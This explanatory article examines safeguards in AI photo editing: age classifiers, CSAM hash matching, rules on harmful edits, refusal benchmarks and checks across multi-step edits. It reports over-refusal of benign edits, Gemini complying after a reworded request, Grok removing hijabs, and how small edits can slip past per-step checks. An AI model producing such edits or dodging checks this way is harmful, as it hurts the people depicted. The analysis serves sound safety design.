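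Google has published more about the controls it gives to developers. In 2025 its documentation for the Gemini API, the service through which other companies use its models, described filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. Developers could loosen or tighten these filters but could not switch off the protections for children. The filters blocked content based on how likely it was to be unsafe, not how severe it was, so they could block a mild image that was almost certainly sexual and let through a worse but more ambiguous one.

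Two products that use the same Google model could therefore treat the same photo differently, depending on the settings their developers chose. The documentation described those settings but included no measurements of how often the filters failed on edits of real people. OpenAI's figures can't be used to estimate this, because a rate of 1.09% on its private set of prompts doesn't show how Gemini or Grok would have done on the same prompts.

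## Detecting people and children in an uploaded photo

A service can apply stricter rules to photos of children only if its software detects that a photo shows a child. Working out who is in a picture involves four different tasks, which people often group together as "facial recognition".

**Face detection** locates faces in a photo. Developers train a network on photos in which people have drawn boxes around faces. The network then draws boxes on new photos and gives each box a confidence score. On the holiday portrait from the hotel terrace, it would draw one box around the sister's face and perhaps another around the face of a guest at the next table. A box doesn't show the person's age or identity. A photo with no boxes can still include a person, such as someone with their back to the camera, whom friends may recognize by a tattoo or a coat.

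**Telling a photo from a drawing** depends on cues such as skin texture, lighting and lens blur. Cartoons are easy to recognize, but lifelike dolls and computer renderings are hard to distinguish from photos. Services usually use the category "photorealistic", which describes how a picture looks, regardless of whether the person exists. The category covers both an AI-generated portrait of a child and a snapshot of a real one, so the service doesn't have to tell them apart.

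**Age estimation** gives an age in years or a probability that the person is under 18. The estimate can only reflect how old the person looks.

**Face recognition** identifies a person by comparing a face embedding with stored ones, for example to match a selfie to an account holder or to spot a celebrity. The other three tasks need no stored faces, so a company can truthfully say it doesn't use face recognition and still estimate the age of everyone in every upload.

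### OpenAI's three labels

For the launch of 4o image generation in March 2025, OpenAI built a new classifier from the under-18 classifier it already used for Sora, its video generator. The new classifier examined every uploaded image and returned one of three labels: no photorealistic person, photorealistic adult, or photorealistic child. If a picture contained both an adult and a child, the label was meant to be "photorealistic child", so a toddler in the background could put an adult's portrait in that category.

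OpenAI tested the classifier on close to 4,000 images of children and adults, some photorealistic and some not.

| Category | Images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photorealistic person of any age | 2,033 | 0.905 | 0.99 |
| Photorealistic child | 1,113 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Photorealistic adult | 919 | 0.80 | 0.776 |

For children, these figures work out as follows:

1,113 × 0.97 ≈ 1,080 children caught, and 33 missed

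1,080 ÷ 0.80 = 1,350 images labelled "child", of which about 270 were false alarms

The other rows allow an estimate of what the 270 false alarms were. About 206 of the 919 adults did not get the "adult" label. The classifier missed a person in about 20 of the 2,033 photorealistic images, so it must have labeled at least 186 of those 206 adults as children. The remaining false alarms, about 65 to 85, were drawings or other non-photorealistic images.

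The classifier labelled roughly one adult in five as a child. OpenAI called its classifiers "highly accurate", which is fair for children, 97% of whom they identified, but overstates their accuracy for adults. The published precision of 0.80 obscures the error rate for adults because the test set contained more children than adults.

### When children are rarer

Children appeared in 55% of the photorealistic test images. OpenAI did not give the share for real uploads, but it is probably much lower. The next table applies the test results to 10,000 photos of real people. It assumes that the classifier still detects 97% of the children, that it labels 21% of the adults as children (the middle of the range above), and that the set contains no drawings.

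| Share of photos showing a child | Children caught | Children missed | Adults labelled "child" | Share of "child" labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,940 | 60 | 1,680 | 46% |
| 10% | 970 | 30 | 1,890 | 66% |
| 5% | 485 | 15 | 1,995 | 80% |
| 1% | 97 | 3 | 2,079 | 96% |

The least certain assumption is that the classifier mistakes 21% of adults for children. If OpenAI made its test hard by filling it with adults in their late teens and twenties, ordinary uploads would include many more people of 40 or 60, whom the classifier should rarely mistake for children. At a rate of 5%, the share of "child" labels that are wrong in the 10% row would fall from 66% to 32%. The recall figure could also be too high, since people upload many dim, blurry pictures.

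### Why the cutoff leans towards "child"

A classifier of this kind usually computes a probability, and its developers choose the cutoff above which a photo counts as showing a child. Let p be the probability of a child, M the harm of treating a child as an adult, and F the harm of treating an adult as a child. Labelling the photo "child" does less expected harm whenever

p × M > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F ÷ (F + M)

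A developer who considers a missed child 20 times as bad as a false alarm should set the cutoff for the label "child" at a probability of 1/21 (about 4.8%). The classifier would then label a photo "child" even if it had a 90% chance of showing an adult. OpenAI has not published its cutoff, but it said it tuned the classifier to label borderline cases "child".

At launch, OpenAI banned editing photos of children, so a young-looking adult misclassified as a child could not edit their own picture at all.

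The potential harm is far greater for a missed child, but a miss does not by itself produce an abusive image. Other checks still ran, including a classifier for sexual content involving minors. It is hard to know how much they protected the 33 missed children, because a later check may have to estimate age from the same face, and if one model classified a girl as an adult, the next may well do the same.

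### How far off age estimates are

In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published tests of six age-estimation algorithms on millions of government photos. On visa photos, the more accurate algorithms were off by about three years on average. Errors were almost always larger for women's faces than for men's, and accuracy also varied by region of birth.

An average error of three years matters a great deal near 18. If the errors follow a bell curve and are as likely to be too high as too low, a woman of 21 would be classed as under 18 about 21% of the time, and a girl of 16 would be classed as 18 or over about 30% of the time. Raising the cutoff to an estimated age of 25 would let fewer than 1% of 16-year-old girls through as adults, but it would also flag 86% of women aged 21 and 9% of women aged 30.

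Newer algorithms have probably improved on those results, but people in holiday photos often don't face the camera in good light, as they do in visa photos.

Less evidence is available on skin tone, and region of birth is only a rough proxy for it. OpenAI did not break down its 2025 results by sex, race or age group. In *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) write that an engineer choosing a tool to detect abuse images typically can't find out how well its age estimation performs across demographic groups.

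### Matching known abuse images

Companies use separate tools to find CSAM. The oldest is perceptual hash matching, which OpenAI's developer guide *Build with child safety in mind* describes as comparing digital fingerprints.

The software reduces an image to a short code, called a perceptual hash, that captures its broad visual pattern. Unlike an ordinary file checksum, which changes completely if one pixel changes, a perceptual hash stays much the same when someone resizes or compresses the picture. The service compares the hash with a list of hashes from confirmed abuse images and treats a small enough difference as a match. It needs matching software, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, and access to a list, but it never has to hold the abuse images itself. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American nonprofit, and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British one,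 both supply lists.

In 2025 OpenAI ran every uploaded image through Safer, a tool from the nonprofit Thorn that checks for matches with known child sexual abuse material. OpenAI rejected confirmed matches, reported them to NCMEC and banned the accounts that uploaded them.

Hash matching can only find images that someone has already identified and listed. It therefore cannot stop the first edit that undresses a pupil in an ordinary school portrait, because neither the portrait nor the new sexual image is on a list.

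### Classifiers for new images

Companies use classifiers to detect abuse images that are not on a list. François and colleagues describe two main ways of building them. One is to train a model on confirmed abuse images, which only a few organisations may lawfully hold. The other is to combine a nudity detector with an age estimator and flag pictures that score high for nudity and low for age.

The combined method makes all the age errors described above. It also misses abuse images that contain no explicit nudity or don't show the child's face. A model trained on real cases has a better chance of catching both kinds.

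Hive's *CSAM Detection* documents a classifier that the company offers with Thorn. The software converts an image into an embedding, permanently deletes the original, and classifies the embedding. A sample result gives scores of 0.98 for "csam", 0.01 for "pornography" and 0.01 for "other". The scores always add up to 1. The difference between "csam" and "pornography" will often be the age of the person shown, so misjudging that age could move a picture from one category to the other.

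NCMEC helped OpenAI develop the classifier described in OpenAI's November model card. The classifier also indicates whether an abuse image may be AI-generated. According to Newsroom America, SafetyKit, an early tester, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children.

The card also breaks the results down by race. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups. It therefore missed about 38.7% of the images of Black children, two and a half to four times the rate for the other groups.

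These figures measure how well the classifier detects abuse, not how well it estimates age, and the cause of the gap is unknown. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that OpenAI depends on third-party datasets and that US racial categories do not measure physical appearance. The makers of rival classifiers publish no comparable figures, so their gaps could be as large or larger. Still, a gap this large is a good reason not to assume that a child-safety tool with a high average score protects all children about equally.

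According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), the card also reports weaker results for the youngest children. Babies are easy to tell from adults, so the difficulty may be that innocent family photos of babies also show a lot of bare skin. OpenAI had not tested the classifier on video. ROOST, a nonprofit that makes free safety software, worked with OpenAI to build the classifier into its review tool, so it isn't a neutral judge, and its list of weak spots is more useful than its praise of the card as a milestone.

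Smaller companies that build photo editors could easily pick the wrong tool. OpenAI offers developers a free general moderation model that accepts both text and images, but its category for sexual content involving minors works only on text. OpenAI tells developers not to send it suspected CSAM.

Outsiders can't easily check any of these tools. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) explains that American law forbids testing AI models with CSAM, even simulated CSAM. Runway, which makes AI video tools, says in *Our Approach to Child Safety* that it tests its models before release "to the extent legally permissible". François and colleagues suggest that a trusted body such as NCMEC could keep a sealed test set and run developers' models on it, so developers wouldn't need to hold the images. OpenAI's card also calls for shared, independent benchmarks.

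### What happens after a match

US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material (CSAM) to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) once they know about it, but does not require them to search for it. OpenAI does search for it, and said in 2025 that it reports every instance, including attempts to request CSAM. According to OpenAI's summary for the first half of 2025, the reports can include the image and identify the user and the child. NCMEC reviews the reports and passes them to the police.

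A false alarm can do much more harm than blocking an edit. A parent whose photo of a toddler in the bath triggers a classifier could lose an account and face an investigation. A low classifier cutoff is reasonable for deciding which photos need stricter editing rules, but it would be reckless as the sole basis for a police report. OpenAI said in 2025 that trained staff review content after a classifier flags possible abuse.

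The number of reports is a poor guide to how much abuse there is. A company may file several reports for one user or one image, and ROOST says that thousands of registered services report too little or nothing. A better detector can also raise the count even if the amount of abuse stays the same.

### Rules on editing photos of children

While OpenAI's launch ban on editing photos of children was in force, users could still generate a photorealistic child from a written description, subject to the other safety rules. The difference makes sense because classmates could circulate an edited picture of a real child, a risk that doesn't apply to an invented one. OpenAI said it would consider whether it could safely allow edits later.

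By September 2025, its usage policies banned sexualising anyone under 18 and "shaming or otherwise stigmatizing the body type or appearance of minors". The second rule would cover an edit that makes a schoolboy look fat to mock him, which a nudity filter would let through. Neither rule would stop a parent from replacing the background in a child's photo, because both concern harm to the child.

OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for Images 2.0 does not state whether the launch ban still applies, and neither does OpenAI's card for Images 2.5. OpenAI may have replaced the ban with rules about harm, but a system card does not list every product rule.

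How much a wrong label affects the user depends on how the label is used. If it only selects a stricter set of rules, a 22-year-old woman whom the classifier mislabels as a child can still replace the background of her photo, and she will notice the mistake only when she asks for something like a swimsuit. A developer can then set an even lower cutoff.

Google's always-on protections for children and the November promise that Grok will refuse explicit images of minors both leave unclear whether a parent may edit a school portrait. Keeping the promise about Grok also depends on its classifiers recognising a 16-year-old girl as a minor.

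## Telling a harmful edit from a harmless one

Once a service has detected an adult in a photo, it still has to decide whether the requested edit would harm that person, and it can't tell from the instruction alone. People routinely remove strangers from holiday snapshots. But Rizwan (2026), in *Grok's 'Terrorist' Test*, described how vague requests to remove "the terrorist" led Grok to erase people based on their clothes and appearance. The choice of whom to remove is insulting in such a case, even though the finished picture may contain nothing offensive.

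A photo alone is as ambiguous as an instruction alone. Software that analyses the two together, as OpenAI says its own does, has more information, but it still needs a rule for deciding which edits are harmful.

### Operation, result and effect

Companies can write a rule against harmful edits in several ways. A rule about operations lists banned changes, such as removing clothes, and allows others, such as changing a background. A rule about results limits what the finished picture may show, usually how much bare skin. A rule about effects forbids edits that sexualise or humiliate the person, or that falsely show them doing something.

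| Edit | Rule against removing clothes | Limit on bare skin | Rule about effect on the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shopper tries a swimsuit on her own photo | Blocks | Depends on the limit | Allows |
| A patient brightens a photo of her breast surgery scar for a doctor | Allows | Blocks | Allows |
| A stranger removes a woman's hijab to mock her | Depends on whether headwear counts | Allows | Blocks |
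| A man adds police and handcuffs to a colleague's portrait to smear him | Allows | Allows | Blocks |

The last column gives the answer most people would want in every row, but the comparison is unfair because the descriptions on the left include who is asking and why, which the service usually doesn't know.

A ban on swimwear would hurt legitimate businesses as well as the shopper. According to Reuters' *Fashion's AI era* (2026), AI-generated models can cut the cost of images for retail websites by 90% or more compared with photo shoots. But a limit on visible skin loose enough to permit swimwear would also have permitted most of the bikini edits on X. In January, X chose the stricter option with its rule on revealing clothing.

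A company could limit how much bare skin an edit adds, rather than how much the finished image shows. A patient could then get a brightened copy of a medical photo, because brightening adds no bare skin. But someone could also sharpen a stolen nude photo, which is a reason to keep a separate limit on the uploaded image.

A rule against removing clothing is hard to apply to headwear. If headwear counts as clothing, the rule prevents a skier from removing a woolly hat from their own photo, but if it doesn't, the rule allows users to remove a hijab from a photo of someone else.

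To fabricate the arrest, the user adds objects and people to the photo without undressing anyone. Adding a birthday cake and a few friends takes the same kind of edit. To apply a rule against false depictions, the software would have to determine whether the arrest happened, which it can't do from a portrait. A company could instead forbid all realistic images of a real person being arrested. That rule would be easier to enforce, but it would also block satire and many jokes made for friends' birthdays.

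### How four systems weighed the image against the words

The clearest measurements of how some commercial editors handled the two inputs come from EditSafetyBench, a test set published in November 2026 in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (Yang, Wu and colleagues). It contains 660 images in 11 risk categories, including sexual content, violence, hate, politics and spam. Each category has 30 safe images and 30 unsafe ones, and half of each group is AI-generated. To avoid borderline cases, the researchers scored candidate images with OpenAI's moderation tool, then chose the safe images with the lowest scores and the unsafe images with the highest.

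Each image was paired with the same nine instructions, for a total of 5,940 pairs. Three instructions were neutral (improve the quality, adjust the brightness, crop), three asked the system to obscure sensitive content or otherwise make the image safer, and three asked it to add or amplify harmful content. Because the instructions were the same for every image, any difference in how a system treated safe and unsafe images must have come from the images.

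The researchers ran all the pairs through Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, OpenAI's GPT Image 1 Mini, Alibaba's Qwen editing service, and the open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) behind that service. The table shows the share of requests each commercial service blocked. The downloaded Qwen model blocked none.

| Image and instruction | Gemini | GPT | Qwen service |
|---|---|---|---|
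| Safe image, neutral edit | 10.6% | 6.8% | 1.5% |
| Safe image, protective edit | 11.2% | 7.2% | 1.5% |
| Safe image, harmful edit | 86.9% | 81.5% | 2.1% |
| Unsafe image, neutral edit | 24.2% | 22.4% | 12.0% |
| Unsafe image, protective edit | 20.2% | 20.5% | 11.0% |
| Unsafe image, harmful edit | 87.3% | 81.7% | 12.3% |

Gemini blocked 87.1% of harmful instructions and GPT blocked 81.6%, with almost no difference between safe and unsafe images. When the instruction was neutral but the image was unsafe, they blocked only 24.2% and 22.4% of edits, respectively. Gemini still blocked neutral edits more than twice as often when the image was unsafe as when it was safe, and GPT more than three times as often, so "vision-blind" is a little too strong.

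It isn't obvious that a service should refuse a neutral edit to an unsafe image. Yang and colleagues score refusal as the better outcome because improving a sexual or hateful picture may help it spread, but they acknowledge that brightening a violent picture may do no new harm.

Refusing an edit is harder to justify when the edit would make the image safer. Gemini and GPT each blocked about a fifth of such requests on unsafe images, so either could have refused to help an editor blur the injured people in a photo of a bombing.

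Those refusals are included in the overall rates for blocked benign edits, 14.0% for Gemini and 11.5% for GPT. On safe images alone, the rates come to 10.9% and 7.0%. But many of the safe images, such as harmless pictures from the violence category, touch on sensitive themes. On 200 ordinary photos from another dataset, Gemini blocked 3.6% of benign edits and GPT 0.7%. These rates are probably closer to what people editing family photos experienced. On those photos, GPT was also less strict about harmful instructions, blocking 68.5%.

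Sexual images were the big exception to the pattern. Across all nine instructions, GPT allowed 14.8% of edits to unsafe sexual images and 60.4% of edits to safe images in that category. Gemini allowed 24.4% and 65.2%, respectively. Harmful instructions made up a third of the requests in each group, but they can't explain the gap. Even if every edit GPT allowed on an unsafe sexual image was neutral or protective, it still blocked 140 of the 180 neutral or protective requests for those images, or 78%. Gemini blocked at least 114, or 63%.

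GPT showed no similar pattern for hate, allowing 68.1% of edits to unsafe images and 65.9% of edits to safe ones. Yang and colleagues think this is likely because developers have worked on nudity classifiers for over a decade, while hateful or political content depends more on context. Companies also disagree about such content. GPT allowed 70.4% of edits to unsafe political images, while Gemini allowed 34.8%.

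These results are for models from 2025, which the companies have since replaced in their main products. The benchmark records whether a system returned an image, not what the image showed, so an "allowed" harmful request may have produced something innocuous. It also isn't limited to photos of people. Its harmful instructions are three general sentences. GPT always blocked one of them but allowed another a third of the time, so the 81.6% figure depends heavily on the wording.

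A more basic gap for undressing edits is that the benchmark doesn't test requests for a specific change of clothes in an ordinary portrait. The harm there comes from combining a safe image with words that would be fine in another context.

Yang and colleagues suggest combining a check on the user's intent with an image filter that can follow different written policies. Piao, Yan and colleagues trained such a filter in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) and made a test set of edited images for it. They had planned to turn safe images into harmful ones and harmful images into safe ones, but Google's Nano Banana would not generate explicit harmful content, so they did only the second. That is a good sign for Nano Banana, but it means the test set has no edits that make a safe image harmful, as an undressing edit does.

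### Hijabs, turbans and habits

Julien Odoul, a far-right member of the French parliament, posted a photo on X of a real Muslim woman, altered to remove her hijab and long-sleeved dress. It is unclear whether Odoul made the image or which software produced it. The Guardian then tried similar edits on four chatbots, using AI-generated portraits. *ChatGPT and Grok remove hijabs from images in Guardian chatbot tests* (Young, 2026) reports that ChatGPT and Grok both removed a woman's hijab but refused to remove a woman's dress.

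Gemini at first refused to remove the hijab, citing the lack of consent, but removed it after the testers reworded the request. It did the same with a Sikh man's turban, and it removed a nun's habit. ChatGPT removed the turban and the habit. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, has no image editor, but answered that it would not remove a real woman's hijab even if it had one.

The chatbots' explanations happen to match the different kinds of rule. Grok described the operation, calling the hijab edit a "relatively straightforward clothing/hair change". ChatGPT described the result, saying that removing a dress "would expose the person's body" and removing a hijab would not. When the testers pressed it, ChatGPT agreed that exposing a woman's hair could violate her privacy or religious practice, which is an argument about effect. Like Grok's posts in January, these explanations are weak evidence of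 company policy. OpenAI, Google and xAI declined to comment.

Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026) cautions that results on simulated people do not prove that every chatbot would do the same to a photo of a real woman. This matters most for Grok, since X's January rule applied to real people. But Gemini cited consent when it refused, so it apparently treated at least that generated portrait as a real person. If the other chatbots did too, the test is a fair guide to how they handle real photos.

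Grok has made such edits on X. An article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm from AI, describes a user with over 180,000 followers who replied to a picture of three women in hijabs and loose robes by asking Grok to remove the hijabs and put the women in revealing outfits. Grok posted an image in response. Young cites a study by the Center for the Study of Organized Hate of 1,326 posts of AI-generated images in India, in which sexualised depictions of Muslim women drew the most engagement, with 6.7 million interactions.

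Australia's definition of an intimate image extends beyond bare skin. It includes real and faked images of people without religious or cultural clothing that they normally wear in public, according to *Image-based abuse*, a page from the country's online safety regulator, eSafety. Under guidance from eSafety (2025), the picture must also show circumstances in which an ordinary person would expect privacy. Odoul's picture showed a woman crossing a street, so it is unclear whether an edit like that would qualify. In Britain, a parliamentary committee has urged the government to cover "culturally intimate" pictures too, according to Arab News' *Non-consensual possession of images of Muslim women without hijabs could become offense*.

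A rule like Australia's depends on what the person normally wears, which a single photo can suggest but not prove. The problem is a little easier for editing software, which can compare the upload with the result. It can detect that a woman's hijab has been removed without any information about what she normally wears.

### Scars, skin and changes nobody requested

Image tools can also make harmful edits that the user didn't request, unlike in the Guardian's test. Moazzam (2026), in *AI algorithms have anti-Muslim biases*, uploaded photos of women in hijabs to 25 paid image and headshot tools, which turn snapshots into professional-looking portraits. Twenty-two of them replaced the hijab with invented hair, though no instruction mentioned the hijab. The other three gave inconsistent results, sometimes with a distorted or partial covering. Moazzam, a researcher at the University of California,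 Berkeley, described the experiment in a letter to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. She doesn't name the tools or say how many photos each received, so the result is striking but not a reliable estimate of how often such tools remove hijabs.

Checking the instruction could not have prevented this, because the instruction was harmless. The user is often the person in the picture. The edit was inaccurate, but the woman who receives the portrait has lost the same thing as the woman in Odoul's post, though less publicly.

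Facial differences raise the same problem. BBC Wales gave five AI tools photos of people with visible differences, such as scars or skin conditions, and asked them to make the person look "normal". Tech Times UK's *'I Don't Know Who That Person Is'* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok removed the differences and left clothes and hair unchanged, while Meta AI and Claude refused. Claude had no image editor, so its refusal is weak evidence about editing. On a second photo, Gemini refused, while ChatGPT and Grok complied again.

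Katie Piper, a British broadcaster who survived an acid attack in 2008, objected after people asked Grok to make her "look normal" (Wetherill, 2026, *Katie Piper calls out Grok AI*). Some people would want that edit of their own face. A limit on bare skin would allow all of these pictures, and the same operation removes a spot from a passport-style portrait.

Rhiannon Morgan, who has a rare genetic skin condition, found that the redness and hard skin on her hands were missing from a photo of her in her workplace newsletter. Tech Times UK says someone had reportedly used AI only to rearrange images. Nobody has established what caused the change. The design company Canva is looking into the case and says it does not retouch photos automatically. *I Asked AI to Add a Dog to My Photo* (Smith, 2026) describes an edit that added the dog but also altered a face. In IBTimes UK's *Stanford Student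 Says Ad Left Him Feeling 'Erased'* (2026), a student alleges that AI edits to a university dining advertisement changed his race and gender.

In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured such changes using 84 portraits, one for each combination of seven racial groups, two genders and six age bands. They gave each portrait to three open-weight editors with 20 instructions, such as showing the person as a chief executive, a cleaner or a wheelchair user. None of the instructions asked for a different race, gender or skin tone. Two AI models then scored the 5,040 edited portraits.

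Between 62% and 71% of the edited portraits had lighter skin than the original, depending on the editor. The rate was 72% to 75% for portraits of Indian and Black people, 54% for East Asian people and 44% for White people. The scorers judged that the person's apparent race had changed in 14% of edits of Indian people and 1% of edits of White people.

People saw much less lightening than the AI scorers did. Thirty paid raters judged 500 of the portraits on the same five-point scale, where 3 means no change in skin tone. Their averages for the three editors were 3.18 to 3.22, while the AI scorers' averages for the same pictures were 3.46 to 3.64. The raters also found that the effect differed by race, so the disparity is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The editing instructions were also chosen to provoke stereotypes, so an ordinary edit, such as replacing a parking lot with the sea,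 may alter skin less.

Seo and colleagues took the editor that changed race most and added a description of the person's visible features, such as skin tone, nose and hair, before the instruction. On the five-point scale for racial change, scores fell by 1.48 points for Black people, 1.23 for Indian people and 0.06 for White people. These reductions look too large to be averages over all the edits. Their mean across seven groups of equal size is 0.87 points, but this editor's average score was only 1.62 on a scale that starts at 1. They may describe a subset of bad cases. It is still plausible that such descriptions reduce racial change, and a provider could add them automatically.

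### Whether nudity is the right line

A limit based on nudity is the easiest to enforce because a human or automatic reviewer can apply it to the finished picture without knowing who asked for it or why. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended a similar test in 2022. Its recommendations, reproduced in the blog post *Sexting* (2022), would judge whether an image is sexual by what a reasonable person sees in it, regardless of where or how it was shared. EditSafetyBench gives a practical reason to use a nudity limit, since the commercial systems responded most strongly to the image itself when the content was sexual.

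A narrow definition of a harmful edit also limits wrongful refusals. A woman who wears a headscarf may want to try a new hair colour on her own photo, and a man with a scar may want to see himself without it. A general ban on edits that could humiliate someone would block both, or make the decision depend on a model's guess about their motives. EVAW (2021), a British coalition against violence towards women, made a related argument for a definition in criminal law that is broad enough to include images that cause serious harm, but does not criminalise everything wrong or troubling.

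The main objection to banning only nudity is that it would still allow harmful edits such as removing a woman's hijab, "correcting" acid scars or fabricating an arrest. Eviane Leidig of the Center for the Study of Organized Hate told the Guardian that removing a Muslim woman's veil may not clearly break platform rules "but it's still harmful". The ban can also block people with legitimate requests, such as a patient who wants to edit a surgery photo.

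A strict ban on nudity is also less clear than it sounds. In the Guardian's test, Grok refused to remove the dress but offered to change it to underwear or a "partial reveal". That offer is consistent with the ban, but for a colleague whose photo someone has uploaded, the underwear version would be nearly as bad as a nude one. Extending the ban to underwear raises the same question about swimwear, and then about leotards.

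These objections are good reasons to add to a nudity rule, but not to drop it. A company could keep a firm limit on nudity and on how much more skin an edit shows, then check the result against the original photo for a short list of other changes, such as removing religious dress, erasing a scar or disability, or inventing a crime or arrest. The list would be incomplete, but developers could test it, which is hard to do with a general instruction to protect dignity. For changes that people often want in their own photos, the software could ask the user to confirm instead of refusing.

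It is unknown how reliably current editors could apply such a list. In the BBC Wales test, Gemini made the requested change to one face but refused to make the same change to the next.

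## Checks across a series of edits

People often edit a photo in rounds, checking the result of each change before making the next. A service that judges each request alone can approve several small changes whose combined result it would have refused as a single request. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026), which presents safety tests for models that handle both text and images, points out that filters often miss such harm when they check one step at a time.

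The check on the finished image catches some violations that are spread across several edits, because a nude picture breaks the rules however many steps led to it. It helps less with edits that are harmful only in comparison with the original photo, such as removing religious dress.

### How small changes add up

Suppose a service scores how much an edit changes a person's expression, from 0 for no change to 1 for a completely different one, and refuses anything above 0.3. A user uploads a portrait of a man with a neutral face and asks for four slight changes, each of which makes him look a little happier. The service compares each result only with the version just before it, and scores every change at 0.2:

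0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.8

All four edits pass, but the man is now grinning and the total change is well over twice the limit. If the service had also compared each result with the original photo, it would have stopped at the second edit, when the change reached 0.4.

These numbers are invented, and real scores may not add up this way. If the score behaves like a distance, the total can't exceed the sum, and it will be smaller if a later edit partly undoes an earlier one. A score for harm may not behave like a distance. A tiny change to the mouth can turn a polite smile into a sneer, which matters more to the man in the portrait than the size of the change suggests.

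A stricter limit on each edit is a poor fix because enough small edits could still add up to a large change, and the limit would block more ordinary single edits.

### Keeping the original for comparison

A better remedy starts with keeping the original upload until the user finishes editing. The service then compares each new result with the previous version, to see what the latest instruction changed, and with the original, to see how the depiction of the person has changed overall.

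If the service has refused to make a change to a photo, it should pass the refusal and the reason for it to the model that judges the next request. Otherwise the model treats a second attempt at the same result as a new and unrelated request.

The comparison with the original must check for particular kinds of change. Turning a holiday portrait into a cartoon birthday card harms nobody but alters nearly every pixel, so a limit on overall difference would block it, while a limit on how much more skin is visible than in the upload would not.

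Each of these additions can also go wrong. If the service mistakes a 22-year-old woman for a child and refuses her first request, a rule that carries refusals forward will extend that mistake to the rest of her session. It would be safer for a refusal to trigger closer checks on related requests than to lock the photo. Errors also build up over a long session. If a check wrongly stops 1% of harmless edits, and its mistakes are independent, it will interrupt almost 10% of harmless ten-edit sessions (1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%).

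Researchers who study the quality of edits have already built similar comparisons. The AI judge in *On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multi-Turn Image Editing* (2026) receives the original photo, every later result and all the editing instructions. But it is prompted to check each result for consistency with the previous version, so it could overlook a slow drift away from the original. The test in *ACEdit* (2026) is closer to what a safeguard needs. It reserves one or two "anchor" objects in each photo that no instruction may edit or mention, and measures how much they have changed after ten edits.

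*Edit-R2* (2026) offers a rough parallel for refusals too. It describes a model trained to follow a standing rule through all later edits. In one example, the rule is that only the object each edit directly involves may turn into cheese. A refusal that carries over to later edits is also a standing rule, but a user who has been refused may try to get around it, while the user in the cheese example has no reason to.

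### What the tests have measured

Few public studies measure safety over a series of edits. Yang and colleagues' benchmark, for instance, pairs each image with one instruction at a time. Lee and colleagues, however, compared different ways of requesting the same harmful picture. They turned each of 781 descriptions of such pictures into several tasks, including a single edit and a series of four instructions. Three AI models judged the outcomes, and their average ratings agreed closely with those of human raters on a subset.

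GPT-5 produced harmful results in 29.0% of the single edits and 31.3% of the series. For Gemini 2.5, the figures were 51.6% and 53.9%. Both gaps are 2.3 points, and with 781 scenarios per task, chance alone could produce a gap of four or five points. The test therefore doesn't show that a series was riskier than a single edit for either product. It also can't show whether either company was checking the series as a whole, because the rates would be nearly equal if the checks were equally strict for both tasks or if they had little effect on either.

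Of the eight open-weight models that could do both tasks, two produced harmful pictures more often in the series and six less often. OmniGen2's rate fell from 44.9% to 17.4%. This may be because weaker editors fail to follow the request through a series of edits. A safeguard probably didn't cause the drop, since Lee and colleagues say that open-source models generate images whether or not the request is safe.

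These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the percentages cover every kind of harm, including violence and dangerous instructions. The series also began with an image the model generated from text, not an uploaded photo of a real person. The test provides little evidence about undressing edits in particular. Lee and colleagues found the models they examined in detail relatively robust against sexual content.

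In *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) tested four chatbots in sustained conversations, and roughly one attempt in three ended with harmful content. The best and worst products differed by a factor of forty. Their summary gives no separate result for photo editing, but a gap that wide is a reason not to assume that different companies' editors protect people equally well.

OpenAI says that Images 2.5 follows instructions more reliably over several edits, keeps earlier changes in place and doesn't degrade the picture over time. It promises more control over editing rounds and more consistent characters in Images 2.6. The company gives no measurements to support these claims, and the usual public tests would not have helped much because, according to *ACEdit*, they chain only three to five edits, too few for drift to build up. *ACEdit*'s own test has 252 chains of ten edits.

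With an older editor, the person in a photo might have looked like somebody else after ten rounds of edits. If a newer editor keeps the person recognisable, the last image in a long series can harm them as much as the first, so checking the whole series matters more.

### When an edited picture comes back as a new upload

A comparison with the original works only while the service knows which picture is the original. If a user starts a new conversation with a portrait that AI has already edited, the service treats that version as the original. The measured change for the grinning man would then reset to zero, although his expression in the portrait is still 0.8 away from his real one.

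Provenance marks could reveal that the picture has been edited before. C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, is a standard for signed metadata that travels with a file and can record which tool made it and when. SynthID is an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind in the picture's pixels. *SynthID-Image* (2025) explains that the software adds the watermark after generation, independently of the model that made the picture. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced that the company would use both, because metadata carries more detail and a watermark is more durable.

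OpenAI's *Content provenance* describes a service that lets developers submit a file and get a separate result for each provenance mark. The C2PA result can include the issuer, the model and the time of generation. An editing tool could run the same check on every upload and limit edits to people more tightly when it finds a mark.

A mark showing that AI made or altered a picture would be a bad reason to refuse an edit outright, because it doesn't show what the photo looked like before or whether the change was harmful. For example, the man who added a sea view to his sister's hotel portrait may come back the next day to add a caption.

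The service would have to recognise its own earlier output to recover the original. OpenAI uses internal reverse-image search to trace videos back to its generator Sora, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content*. A similar search could trace an edited portrait back to the first upload, but only if the company had kept both.

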